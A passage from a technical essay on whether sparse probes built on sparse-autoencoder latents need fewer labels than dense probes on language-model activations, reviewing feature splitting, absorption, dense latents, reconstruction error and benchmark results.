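Wider dictionaries tend to replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For a label that matches the broad concept, k is then the number of narrow latents. Suppose "this text is not in English" splits evenly into one latent per language, and 256 of 512 labelled examples are positive. By the earlier rule of thumb, a latent has to fire on at least about eight labelled examples for the Lasso to find it. The Lasso could therefore find the latents for around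 32 languages, but not for 100. Splitting makes the narrower label "this text is in French" easier to learn, since its k drops to one.

David Chanin and colleagues identified feature absorption, a less orderly form of the same problem. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both whenever a pig comes up. It can use one fewer active latent by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent inactive on pigs, so that the "mammal" latent represents only mammals other than pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

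Absorption raises k but leaves most of the signal in one weight. With balanced labels, a latent that misses 5% of the positive examples and never fires on negative ones explains about 90% of the variation in the labels. Specialised latents cover the remaining words, but most of them will rarely or never fire in a small labelled set. The Lasso will therefore select the main latent and leave out the others. This is fine for average accuracy but more worrying for a monitor, because the misses aren't random, and the probe may fail every time a particular word or situation comes up.

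Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features at several levels at once. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on at most 50 million tokens often had less absorption than the reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million.

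Another approach is to change how the encoder chooses latents. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) starts from evidence that a broad concept and its subtypes have perpendicular directions, while the subtypes' directions overlap with one another. Standard SAEs failed to recover this structure from artificial data. The paper's encoder recovered it better by selecting the best-matching latent, subtracting its contribution and repeating the process on what remains. According to Noroozi and colleagues, later work found that step-by-step selection like this improves reconstruction on language models, but hasn't reduced absorption or improved probing with few latents.

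### Features with more than one dimension

Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that some features of language models need more than one direction to represent. For instance, the days of the week lie on a circle, and so do the months. A label such as "this month is in summer" depends roughly on the month's position on its circle, so a probe that uses the two coordinates of the circle's plane has k = 2.

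SAE latents offer directions instead of planes. If only one latent may be active for the month, every point on the circle needs a latent close to it. Reconstructing every point to within 10% takes 32 latents, and to within 5% it takes 63. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature with d dimensions and at most q active latents to represent it, where q is less than d, the number of directions needed for a relative error of e grows at least in proportion to

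(1/e)^((d − q)/q).

If q is at least d, then d directions are enough, provided that their values can be negative. But an SAE trained with a penalty on the sum of latent values can still lower that penalty by using more directions. For example, the penalty for a point of length one, halfway between two perpendicular directions, is 1.41 if the SAE builds it from those two and 1 if the point has its own latent.

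In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 SAE latents that responded to the names of months. They also trained a dictionary whose units are small groups of directions that activate together, and the same procedure found eight such groups. Two of the groups accounted for 67% of the response, while the top twelve SAE latents accounted for 28%. On GPT-2, with the same budget, the grouped dictionary had less absorption and predicted members of families such as months better from a few coordinates, but it reconstructed activations less accurately.

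A feature of this kind can turn a Lasso readout with two weights into one with dozens. The natural remedy is the group Lasso, which penalises the length of each group's weight vector and so keeps or drops whole groups. It requires the groups to be specified in advance, and a grouped dictionary provides them.

### Latents that change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn quite different latents. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30% of latents on Llama-3-8B had a counterpart in another run, as cited in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026).

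Differences between SAEs' latents have surprisingly little effect on prediction. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the latents closely matched one in the reference, and with 50 million tokens, 29% did. Yet the average accuracy of single-latent probes hardly changed. This may be because the SAEs learn different axes for the same space, since other work they cite found that unstable latents tend to span the same subspaces in every run.

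A concept's k can therefore change with the dictionary. The same concept could need one latent in one dictionary and four in another, even if the average k over many concepts stays the same. A researcher should repeat the fit on a second dictionary, trained from a different initialization, before presenting the selected latents as an explanation.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

Some SAE latents are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) show in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that this density comes from the activations rather than from a failure of training to find a sparse code. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted a subspace spanned by the same number of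 ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again.

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Latent values can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one quantity that takes both signs. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent:

- Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or document.
- Some raise or lower the probability of every next token that starts with a given letter. These made up a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25.
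- Some help control how uncertain the model's prediction is.
- Some separate nouns, verbs and other content words from function words.
- One pair reconstructs most of the direction in which activations vary the most.

These categories cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The others may be mixtures of sparse features or arbitrary axes for a dense subspace.

Dense latents are evidence against a fully sparse code, but they aren't necessarily a problem for the Lasso. If a label depends on one pair of opposite latents, then k = 2, and both latents fire often enough to estimate their weights from a small dataset. The Lasso would do worse if the dense latents were an arbitrary set of axes, because a label that depends on one true direction would then need weights on many latents.

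Another kind of dense latent may mark whatever topic is currently active in a text. If so, no fixed weight on these latents can stand for one concept in every text, which is a problem for any linear probe. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with several such pairs, a language model judge could nearly always match the continuation to examples from the same text, but it called 53% to 80% of cases unclear when the examples came from other texts.

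### What SAEs leave out

A label can also depend on information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the usual measure can hide how much is missing. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, which appear mainly on certain tokens. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which makes its overall score look good. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the share left unexplained elsewhere is about

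1/(1 − w)

times the reported one. In GPT-2, w is 0.97, so an SAE that explains 99.6% of the variance overall leaves about 13% of the rest unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% overall and left 33% of the rest unexplained.

The large direction also makes SAEs less reproducible. A single latent along it could represent it, but so can several latents that point partly along it, if their other components cancel. Each training run finds a different set. These latents look very important because when one is removed, the other components no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones.

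Adding the Lasso's penalty on the sum of latent values largely fixed this in GPT-2, raising the share of the top 50 with a counterpart from 6% to 95%. The penalty works here because a latent that points only partly along the large direction needs a larger value to make the same contribution.

Delisle and Tan propose removing the large direction from the activations, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the direction back when reconstructing. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the large direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models.

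The bypass changed the average accuracy of probes with 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model, across four tasks that included film-review sentiment and news topics. I think this means massive activations are mainly a problem for people who interpret individual latents. The missing 12% to 33% is a more general problem, because the bypass recovers only part of it.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activations can predict much of an SAE's reconstruction error. So the error has structure, and it may contain parts of the concepts people want to probe. A prober could add the error to the regression as 4,096 extra regressors, with a ridge penalty on these and a Lasso penalty on the latents. This is the same idea as the lava estimator.

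### Sparse computations

The evidence so far is about reading a label from one layer. To study whether the network's computations are sparse, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that still reproduces a behaviour when the researchers set all other units to their average values.

Samuel Marks and colleagues built such circuits from SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, mainly for subject-verb agreement. About 100 units explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining even half of the behaviour with neurons took about 1,500 of them in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. However, some of the units in the SAE circuits were the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and the circuits explained much less of the behaviour when the errors in the residual stream were left out. The computation was therefore less sparse than the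 number of latents suggests.

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace the computation behind a single output. The method replaces the feed-forward layers with a sparse substitute, holds the attention patterns fixed and removes weak contributions. Removing them typically cut the number of units tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. But the substitute on its own predicted the same next token as the original model on only about half of the prompts tested, and the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter.

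Changing a few latents is a harder test than keeping a few hundred. Delisle and Tan set five of the 50 most important latents to their values in a sentence with a singular subject instead of a plural one, or the reverse. They counted a success if the model switched between "is" and "are", and did not switch when a noun other than the subject had changed. This worked about 64% of the time in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-1.4B, it never worked with the original ranking of latents, but worked 37.5% of the time after the bypass. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it never worked more than about 4% of the time. Five latents can control agreement in some models, but not necessarily in all.

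Along the axes of the residual stream, effects seem to be much more spread out. Nalagatla and colleagues reversed the signs of a concept's coordinates while the model was running. This made words related to the concept less likely, but only once they had reversed roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. Reversing random coordinates had no effect.

### Sparsity found and sparsity imposed

Most of these methods impose sparsity themselves. Researchers choose how many latents are active in a TopK SAE and when to stop pruning a circuit. It is therefore more informative to measure how much the restriction worsens the model's performance. Noroozi and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with reconstructions from 40 latents per token. This preserved 98% of the difference in loss between the intact model and one with the layer's activations set to zero. However, setting a whole layer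 to zero damages the model so much that the missing 2% could still be a noticeable loss of ability.

In Jacobian SAEs, Lucy Farnik and colleagues train one dictionary on the inputs of a feed-forward layer and another on its outputs, with an added penalty on connections between the two. This made the connections much sparser with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. As a control, they applied the same penalty to the same models with randomised weights. The connections were sparser in the trained models, and this difference must come from what the models learned.

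Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to be zero. They found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, which determines whether a string in code closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 units and nine connections. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. These models show that a network can work with few connections per unit, but they provide little evidence that ordinary networks work this way.

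Even if a mapping is sparse, the readout for a label that a person assigns may not be. Sparse mappings matter more when the label is itself an activation, such as the value of a later latent that a researcher wants to explain using earlier ones. Researchers can get as many of these labels as they want by running the network, so the main obstacle is correlated regressors rather than a shortage of labels.

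| Kind of sparsity | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | What it implies for the Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code | 40 latents per token preserve 98% of the loss difference in Gemma-2-2B (Noroozi and colleagues) | Dense latents come from the activations (Sun and colleagues), and 12% to 33% of the variance outside the largest direction is missing (Delisle and Tan) | Very little, since k can be large when few latents are active |
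| Sparse readout from neurons | Single neurons for French text and Go code (Gurnee and colleagues) | Early layers store compound words in groups of neurons that respond to many things | Promising for broad properties of a text in middle layers |
| Sparse readout from residual-stream axes | Groups of words have characteristic signs on 44 to 181 axes (Nalagatla and colleagues) | Single axes get only about 65% on text classification (Karvonen and colleagues) | At most a modest lead over ridge |
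| Sparse readout from SAE latents | Single latents clearly beat single axes (Karvonen and colleagues) | Partly random SAEs do about as well (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*), and splitting and absorption raise k | A large gain if a few latents match the label, with a risk of systematic misses |
| Sparse mapping | About 500 units explain most of subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B (Marks and colleagues) | The circuits depend on reconstruction errors, and sparse substitutes often change the output | Useful for explaining one unit from others, but no guarantee of a small k for a person's label |

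## Do sparse probes need fewer labels in practice?

Experiments on language models have mostly not found that sparse probes on SAE latents need fewer labels than dense probes on raw activations, although sparse probes should need far fewer if a concept depends on only a few latents. The main evidence comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, with as few as two training examples.

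### How the usual SAE probe works

Kantamneni and colleagues build an SAE probe in four steps.

1. Run each training example through the language model, take the activation at the last token, and compute its latent values with the SAE's encoder.
2. For each latent, subtract its mean value on the negative examples from its mean value on the positive ones.
3. Keep the latents with the largest differences in absolute value, usually the top 16 or 128.
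4. Fit a logistic regression with the Lasso's penalty to these latents. Try ten penalties and use the one with the best AUROC on validation data.

Statisticians call steps 2 and 3 marginal screening because they evaluate each latent separately. In the theory, the Lasso is fit to all the regressors at once. Here it is fit only to the latents that pass screening, so it can drop a bad latent but can't recover a good one that screening removed.

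Screening on raw differences between class means favours latents with large values. Suppose a relevant latent has the value 2 on a fifth of the positive examples and is zero everywhere else, so its class means differ by 0.4. An irrelevant latent has the value 10 on half of all examples, whatever their class. With 32 balanced labels, the difference between its class means has a standard deviation of about 1.8 by chance, so screening will usually rank it above the relevant one. Dividing each difference by its standard error would reduce this problem.

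Screening also ignores how latents combine. It lets in near-copies of one latent and excludes any latent whose mean is the same in both classes, even one that would cancel noise in another. The second coordinate cancelled noise in this way in the earlier example with correlated noise.

With few labels, irrelevant latents can also displace relevant ones by chance. Suppose a prober keeps the 16 latents, out of 131,072, whose class means differ most in the sample, and suppose the latents are independent Gaussians with equal variance. With 32 labels, about 16 irrelevant latents will have sample class means at least 1.4 standard deviations apart. A relevant latent needs a true gap of about that size to have an even chance of being kept, and a latent with such a gap would classify 75% of examples correctly by itself. With 1,024 labels, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations is enough. These numbers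 are rough because real latents are correlated and mostly zero, but they suggest that screening discards many moderately useful latents when labels are scarce.

### The test on 113 datasets

The datasets all have yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a text message is spam, or whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, and SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents.

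Kantamneni and colleagues applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and small neural networks. They then tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had these five, in a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates and compared the two results. This avoids the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test set.

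The researchers used test scores from the standard datasets to decide which SAEs to include, which gave the SAEs a slight advantage. They chose those with the most active latents per input. Dictionary size made little difference.

The experiment on scarce data used 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the number of labels per regressor for five of these sizes.

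| Labels (approximate) | Per activation coordinate (δ) | Per latent, 131,072 latents | Per latent after keeping 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 103 | 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| 531 | 0.15 | 0.004 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 0.29 | 0.008 | 8 |

Every training set has fewer labels than the activations have coordinates, and the theory predicts the largest gains from sparsity in this case. With 1,024 labels, there are eight labels per latent, so fitting the final regression is fairly easy and most of the difficulty is in choosing the latents.

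### What happened with scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

With 1,024 examples (or as many as the dataset had), the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC fell slightly. This drop alone is weak evidence against SAE probes, because adding six of them (three dictionary sizes, each with two numbers of latents) gave the procedure more chances to pick a method whose validation score was high by luck. But SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression on average in a direct comparison.

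They then made the problem harder in four ways.

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Quiver of arrows | No average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | Quiver of arrows | No average gain at any ratio |
| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% flipped at random | Ridge logistic regression against one SAE probe | Worse on average |
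| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, 300 shifted test examples each | Ridge logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

With very small training sets, most methods had a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probes. At these sizes, the test therefore mostly compares one SAE probe with one baseline, and the data had little influence on which two were chosen. It shows that switching to SAE probes by default doesn't help on average, but someone who knew which latents to use might still do better.

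The theory in the earlier sections partly predicts the result for noisy labels. If the best readout explains 80% of the variation in clean labels, flipping 30% of the labels at random reduces this to 13%. With labels this noisy, the Lasso loses most of its advantage over ridge even when only ten coordinates matter.

A single latent can also generalize poorly under distribution shift. In one dataset, the label is whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the shifted test sentences are in French. One latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences and 0.64 on the French ones. It didn't fire at all on the French translation of the phrase.

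A probe could also fail under shift because it relies on latents only accidentally related to the label. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the top eight latents for three datasets and OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant latents weren't the main cause. Even the relevant latents represented something narrower than the concept.

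Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the other tests on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs. They again found no average gain, though the SAE probes had a clearer advantage on a few datasets than on any in the Gemma tests. They also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Combining latents across tokens

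Earlier, in October 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on dictionary features slightly outperformed classifiers built on raw activations on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. Their method took the maximum of each feature over all the tokens in a prompt, while Kantamneni's probes used only the last token.

Taking the maximum over tokens suits latents better than raw coordinates. If a latent fires on one dangerous phrase, its maximum is high no matter where the phrase occurs. The maximum of a residual-stream coordinate means little, because the coordinate's axis has no special role. Bricken's baseline used the maximum of each coordinate, which may have made the baseline too weak.

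Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and SAE probes on the maximum over tokens beat last-token baselines on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a better baseline, which learns one vector to weight the tokens and another to predict the label. So most of the apparent benefit came from looking at more tokens.

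In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for SAE probes on safety-relevant datasets. Their probes used every latent in the dictionary, combined across tokens and then converted to 0 or 1, while their baselines used only a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted their own combined latents to 0 or 1, their probes performed worse.

### Dictionaries trained on longer passages

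A better dictionary might give sparse probes an advantage that ordinary SAEs don't. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single-token activations. One version, Cross-Chunk, uses one chunk's latents to predict the average activation of the neighbouring chunk in the same document. This should favour latents that track a passage's subject, because details of wording rarely carry over from one chunk to the next.

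The classification test used Qwen3.5-9B-Base and scientific papers from eight fields, such as economics and statistics. Wang and colleagues fitted probes with between 1 and 256 labels per field, or 8 to 2,048 in total. The activations have 4,096 coordinates, so δ runs from 0.002 to 0.5. Cross-Chunk had the best average score across these numbers of labels. It also classified 82.9% of papers from 2023 or later correctly, more than any other SAE.

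This is evidence that the choice of dictionary matters when labels are scarce. It doesn't show that latents work better than raw activations, because the classification test compares SAEs only with one another. The paper does include a raw-activation baseline, but in a separate test that matches passages from the same document. The probes also don't seem to be sparse. The researchers fitted them with L-BFGS, which is designed for smooth functions and so suits a ridge penalty but not a Lasso penalty. They also used the same penalty strength for every SAE, although a given penalty shrinks a probe more when the latent values are small. The experiment would be much more useful if they added a ridge probe on the averaged activations and tuned every penalty.

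### Solving a Lasso problem for every input

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, look for the fault in the latents themselves. An SAE's encoder computes all its latents in one pass, with weights fixed during training. Sparse coding instead finds the latent values z for each activation x by minimising

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. This is the Lasso with an activation in place of the labels and the dictionary in place of the table of examples. The researchers solve it with FISTA, which repeatedly takes a step to reduce the squared error, soft-thresholds the values, and uses momentum to converge faster. To learn a dictionary as well, they alternate between updating z and D, as KSVD does, and call the method DL-FISTA.

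They first tested the method on artificial data in which each input had ten active features and the label depended on one of them. That feature appeared only alongside features from one half of the set in training, and only alongside features from the other half in testing. A probe that had learned to use the accompanying features instead of the feature itself would therefore fail the test.

A probe on sparse codes computed with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. With a dictionary learned by DL-FISTA, accuracy was 92% for 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With many more features, DL-FISTA no longer learned the right directions, and the probe on its codes was less accurate than the linear probe.

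To find the cause of the SAEs' poor results, Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. This made little difference on their main measure of how well the latents matched the true features, although it closed part of the gap on some other measures. A better encoder couldn't help much because many of the dictionary directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, the typical cosine between a learned direction and the matching true one was only 0.2 to 0.35. Even when an SAE activated the correct number of latents, about 97% of them were the wrong ones.

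The results on language models are much less dramatic. The table shows average accuracy on eight text-classification datasets.

| Model | Raw activations | SAE latents | DL-FISTA codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets in Gemma, but its lead over raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points in both models. The Pythia probes had 4,000 training examples for activations with 512 coordinates (a δ of about 8), so this wasn't a test with few labels. It also didn't include new combinations of concepts, where the benefit was largest on the artificial data.

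### When the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial test in which every activation is a sum of known features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each input. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies, so a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is.

The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). The best SAE's detectors averaged about 0.88. Logistic probes trained on the raw activations to detect the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

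The experiment shows that SAEs can miss a lot even when the activations are sparse sums of linear features. But the probes had a large data advantage over the SAE latents, which had no labels. The probes had about 1.6 million labelled examples for 768 coordinates (a δ of about 2,000), and the researchers tuned a threshold for each probe.

A rough calculation suggests that the ranking could reverse with few labels. A latent with precision and recall of 0.88 on a rare feature would be about 94% accurate on a balanced dataset. The earlier formula for the difference of class means implies that a dense probe needs about 100 balanced labels to match that accuracy, if each input has 34 active features with random directions and equal strength. Wainwright's formula implies that about 20 labels are enough to pick out one relevant latent among 4,096. A sparse probe should therefore have an advantage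 between roughly 20 and 100 labels, if the label matches a single latent. Repeating the benchmark with training sets of this size would be an easy way to check.

### Why the advantage hasn't appeared

One explanation is that most labels don't have sparse readouts in these dictionaries. When Kantamneni and colleagues increased the number of latents in a probe from 1 to 512, AUROC rose on almost every dataset, usually without a sharp jump. But splitting and absorption can produce this gradual rise even when the network has a single feature for the concept, so the curves are better evidence about the SAE's latents than about the network.

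Poor dictionaries are a related explanation, and the artificial data supports it well. The support from language models is weaker because their true features are unknown. In Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the SAE by 1.2 points, which suggests that better latents help somewhat, but the improved latents only matched raw activations.

Screening probably hurts SAE probes below about 100 labels, where it keeps a latent only if the gap between its class means is large. Screening is a less convincing explanation for why SAE probes still did slightly worse than the baselines at 1,024 labels, where it keeps much weaker latents.

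Finally, ridge may do much better than the theory for independent coordinates predicts. With 1,024 labels and 3,584 independent Gaussian coordinates, a tuned ridge probe would have an AUROC of about 0.69, even if the label were exactly the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. In Kantamneni et al., logistic regression on the last token scored 0.75 for whether a historical figure was a politician, 0.96 for whether a person was a journalist, and 1.00 for "living room". Presumably, as with the earlier statements about cities, the useful directions had high variance and the effective dimension was low, so a sparse probe could do little better.

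This last explanation seems the most important for the ordinary tests with hundreds of labels, since it explains why the baselines did so well. It doesn't explain the failures under distribution shift, where the narrow "living room" latent suggests that the dictionary is the cause. We can't tell from the existing experiments how much of the problem is due to screening when there are only a few dozen labels.

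### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The explanations imply different results for a prober who already knows which latents to use. An experimenter could test this on a dataset with, say, 20,000 labels by using half of them to choose the latents and small samples from the other half to fit the probes.

1. On the large half, fit a ridge probe on the activations, a sparse probe on a few latents, and a dense probe on all the latents. These show how much information each representation contains when labels are plentiful.
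2. Draw training sets of 16 to 1,024 examples from the other half, keeping some examples for testing. On each training set, fit a ridge probe on the activations and the usual SAE probe, which has to choose its own latents.
3. On the same training sets, fit a probe that uses the latents chosen on the large half. It has few labels for its weights but doesn't have to search for latents.
4. Fit the ridge probe again after whitening the activations, which means rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. Unlabelled text can supply the activations needed to estimate the variances.

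| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| With plentiful labels, a few latents do worse than all of them, and all of them match the activations | The readout isn't sparse in this dictionary |
| With plentiful labels, even all the latents do worse than the activations | The dictionary loses relevant information |
| With few labels, the latents chosen in advance beat ridge, but the usual SAE probe doesn't | Screening picks the wrong latents |
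| With few labels, the latents chosen in advance only tie with ridge, and ridge gets much worse after whitening | Low effective dimension already gives ridge most of the benefit |

More than one explanation can be true of the same dataset, so it would be best to measure each gap in AUROC rather than pick one explanation. The experiment should also include a Lasso on all the latents without screening. If this Lasso did much better than the usual SAE probe, researchers could fix part of the problem without training a new dictionary.

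### What readable latents are good for

A sparse probe can be useful even if it isn't more accurate, because people can look at what its latents respond to. In one of Kantamneni's datasets, the task is to tell whether a human or ChatGPT wrote a text. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Punctuation predicted the label because of a flaw in the dataset, in which the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In three datasets of news articles, a single latent that seemed to respond to the length of the text had an AUROC of about 0.99. A news-topic probe could therefore score highly on these datasets without having found the topic.

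Latents also helped to find wrong labels. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its output didn't match the label were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the original on 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority label more often than a logistic probe trained on the original labels did. This makes sense because a probe with thousands of weights can learn to reproduce labelling errors. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been worse where the original labels were right.

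Ordinary logistic probes can also find such problems. When the researchers ran the logistic probe for human and AI text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. A logistic probe on CoLA exposed mislabelled sentences too. Latents have a practical advantage because public databases already describe many of them, and because one probe can reveal several separate cues instead of a single mixture.

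Those descriptions can mislead. A latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who trusted the description would have thrown out a good latent as spurious. It is safer to read examples on which the latent fires, including some from outside the training dataset.

Labels can also help choose latents for changing a model's behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched single latents in Gemma 2 to tags on Stack Exchange posts, using only tags with at least 50 examples. They kept the latents that also had a strong effect on the model's output. Steering with these latents worked substantially better than an earlier benchmark had reported for SAEs, and nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not as well as prompting the model. Unlike in the earlier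 benchmark, they also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, so better latents may account for only part of the improvement.
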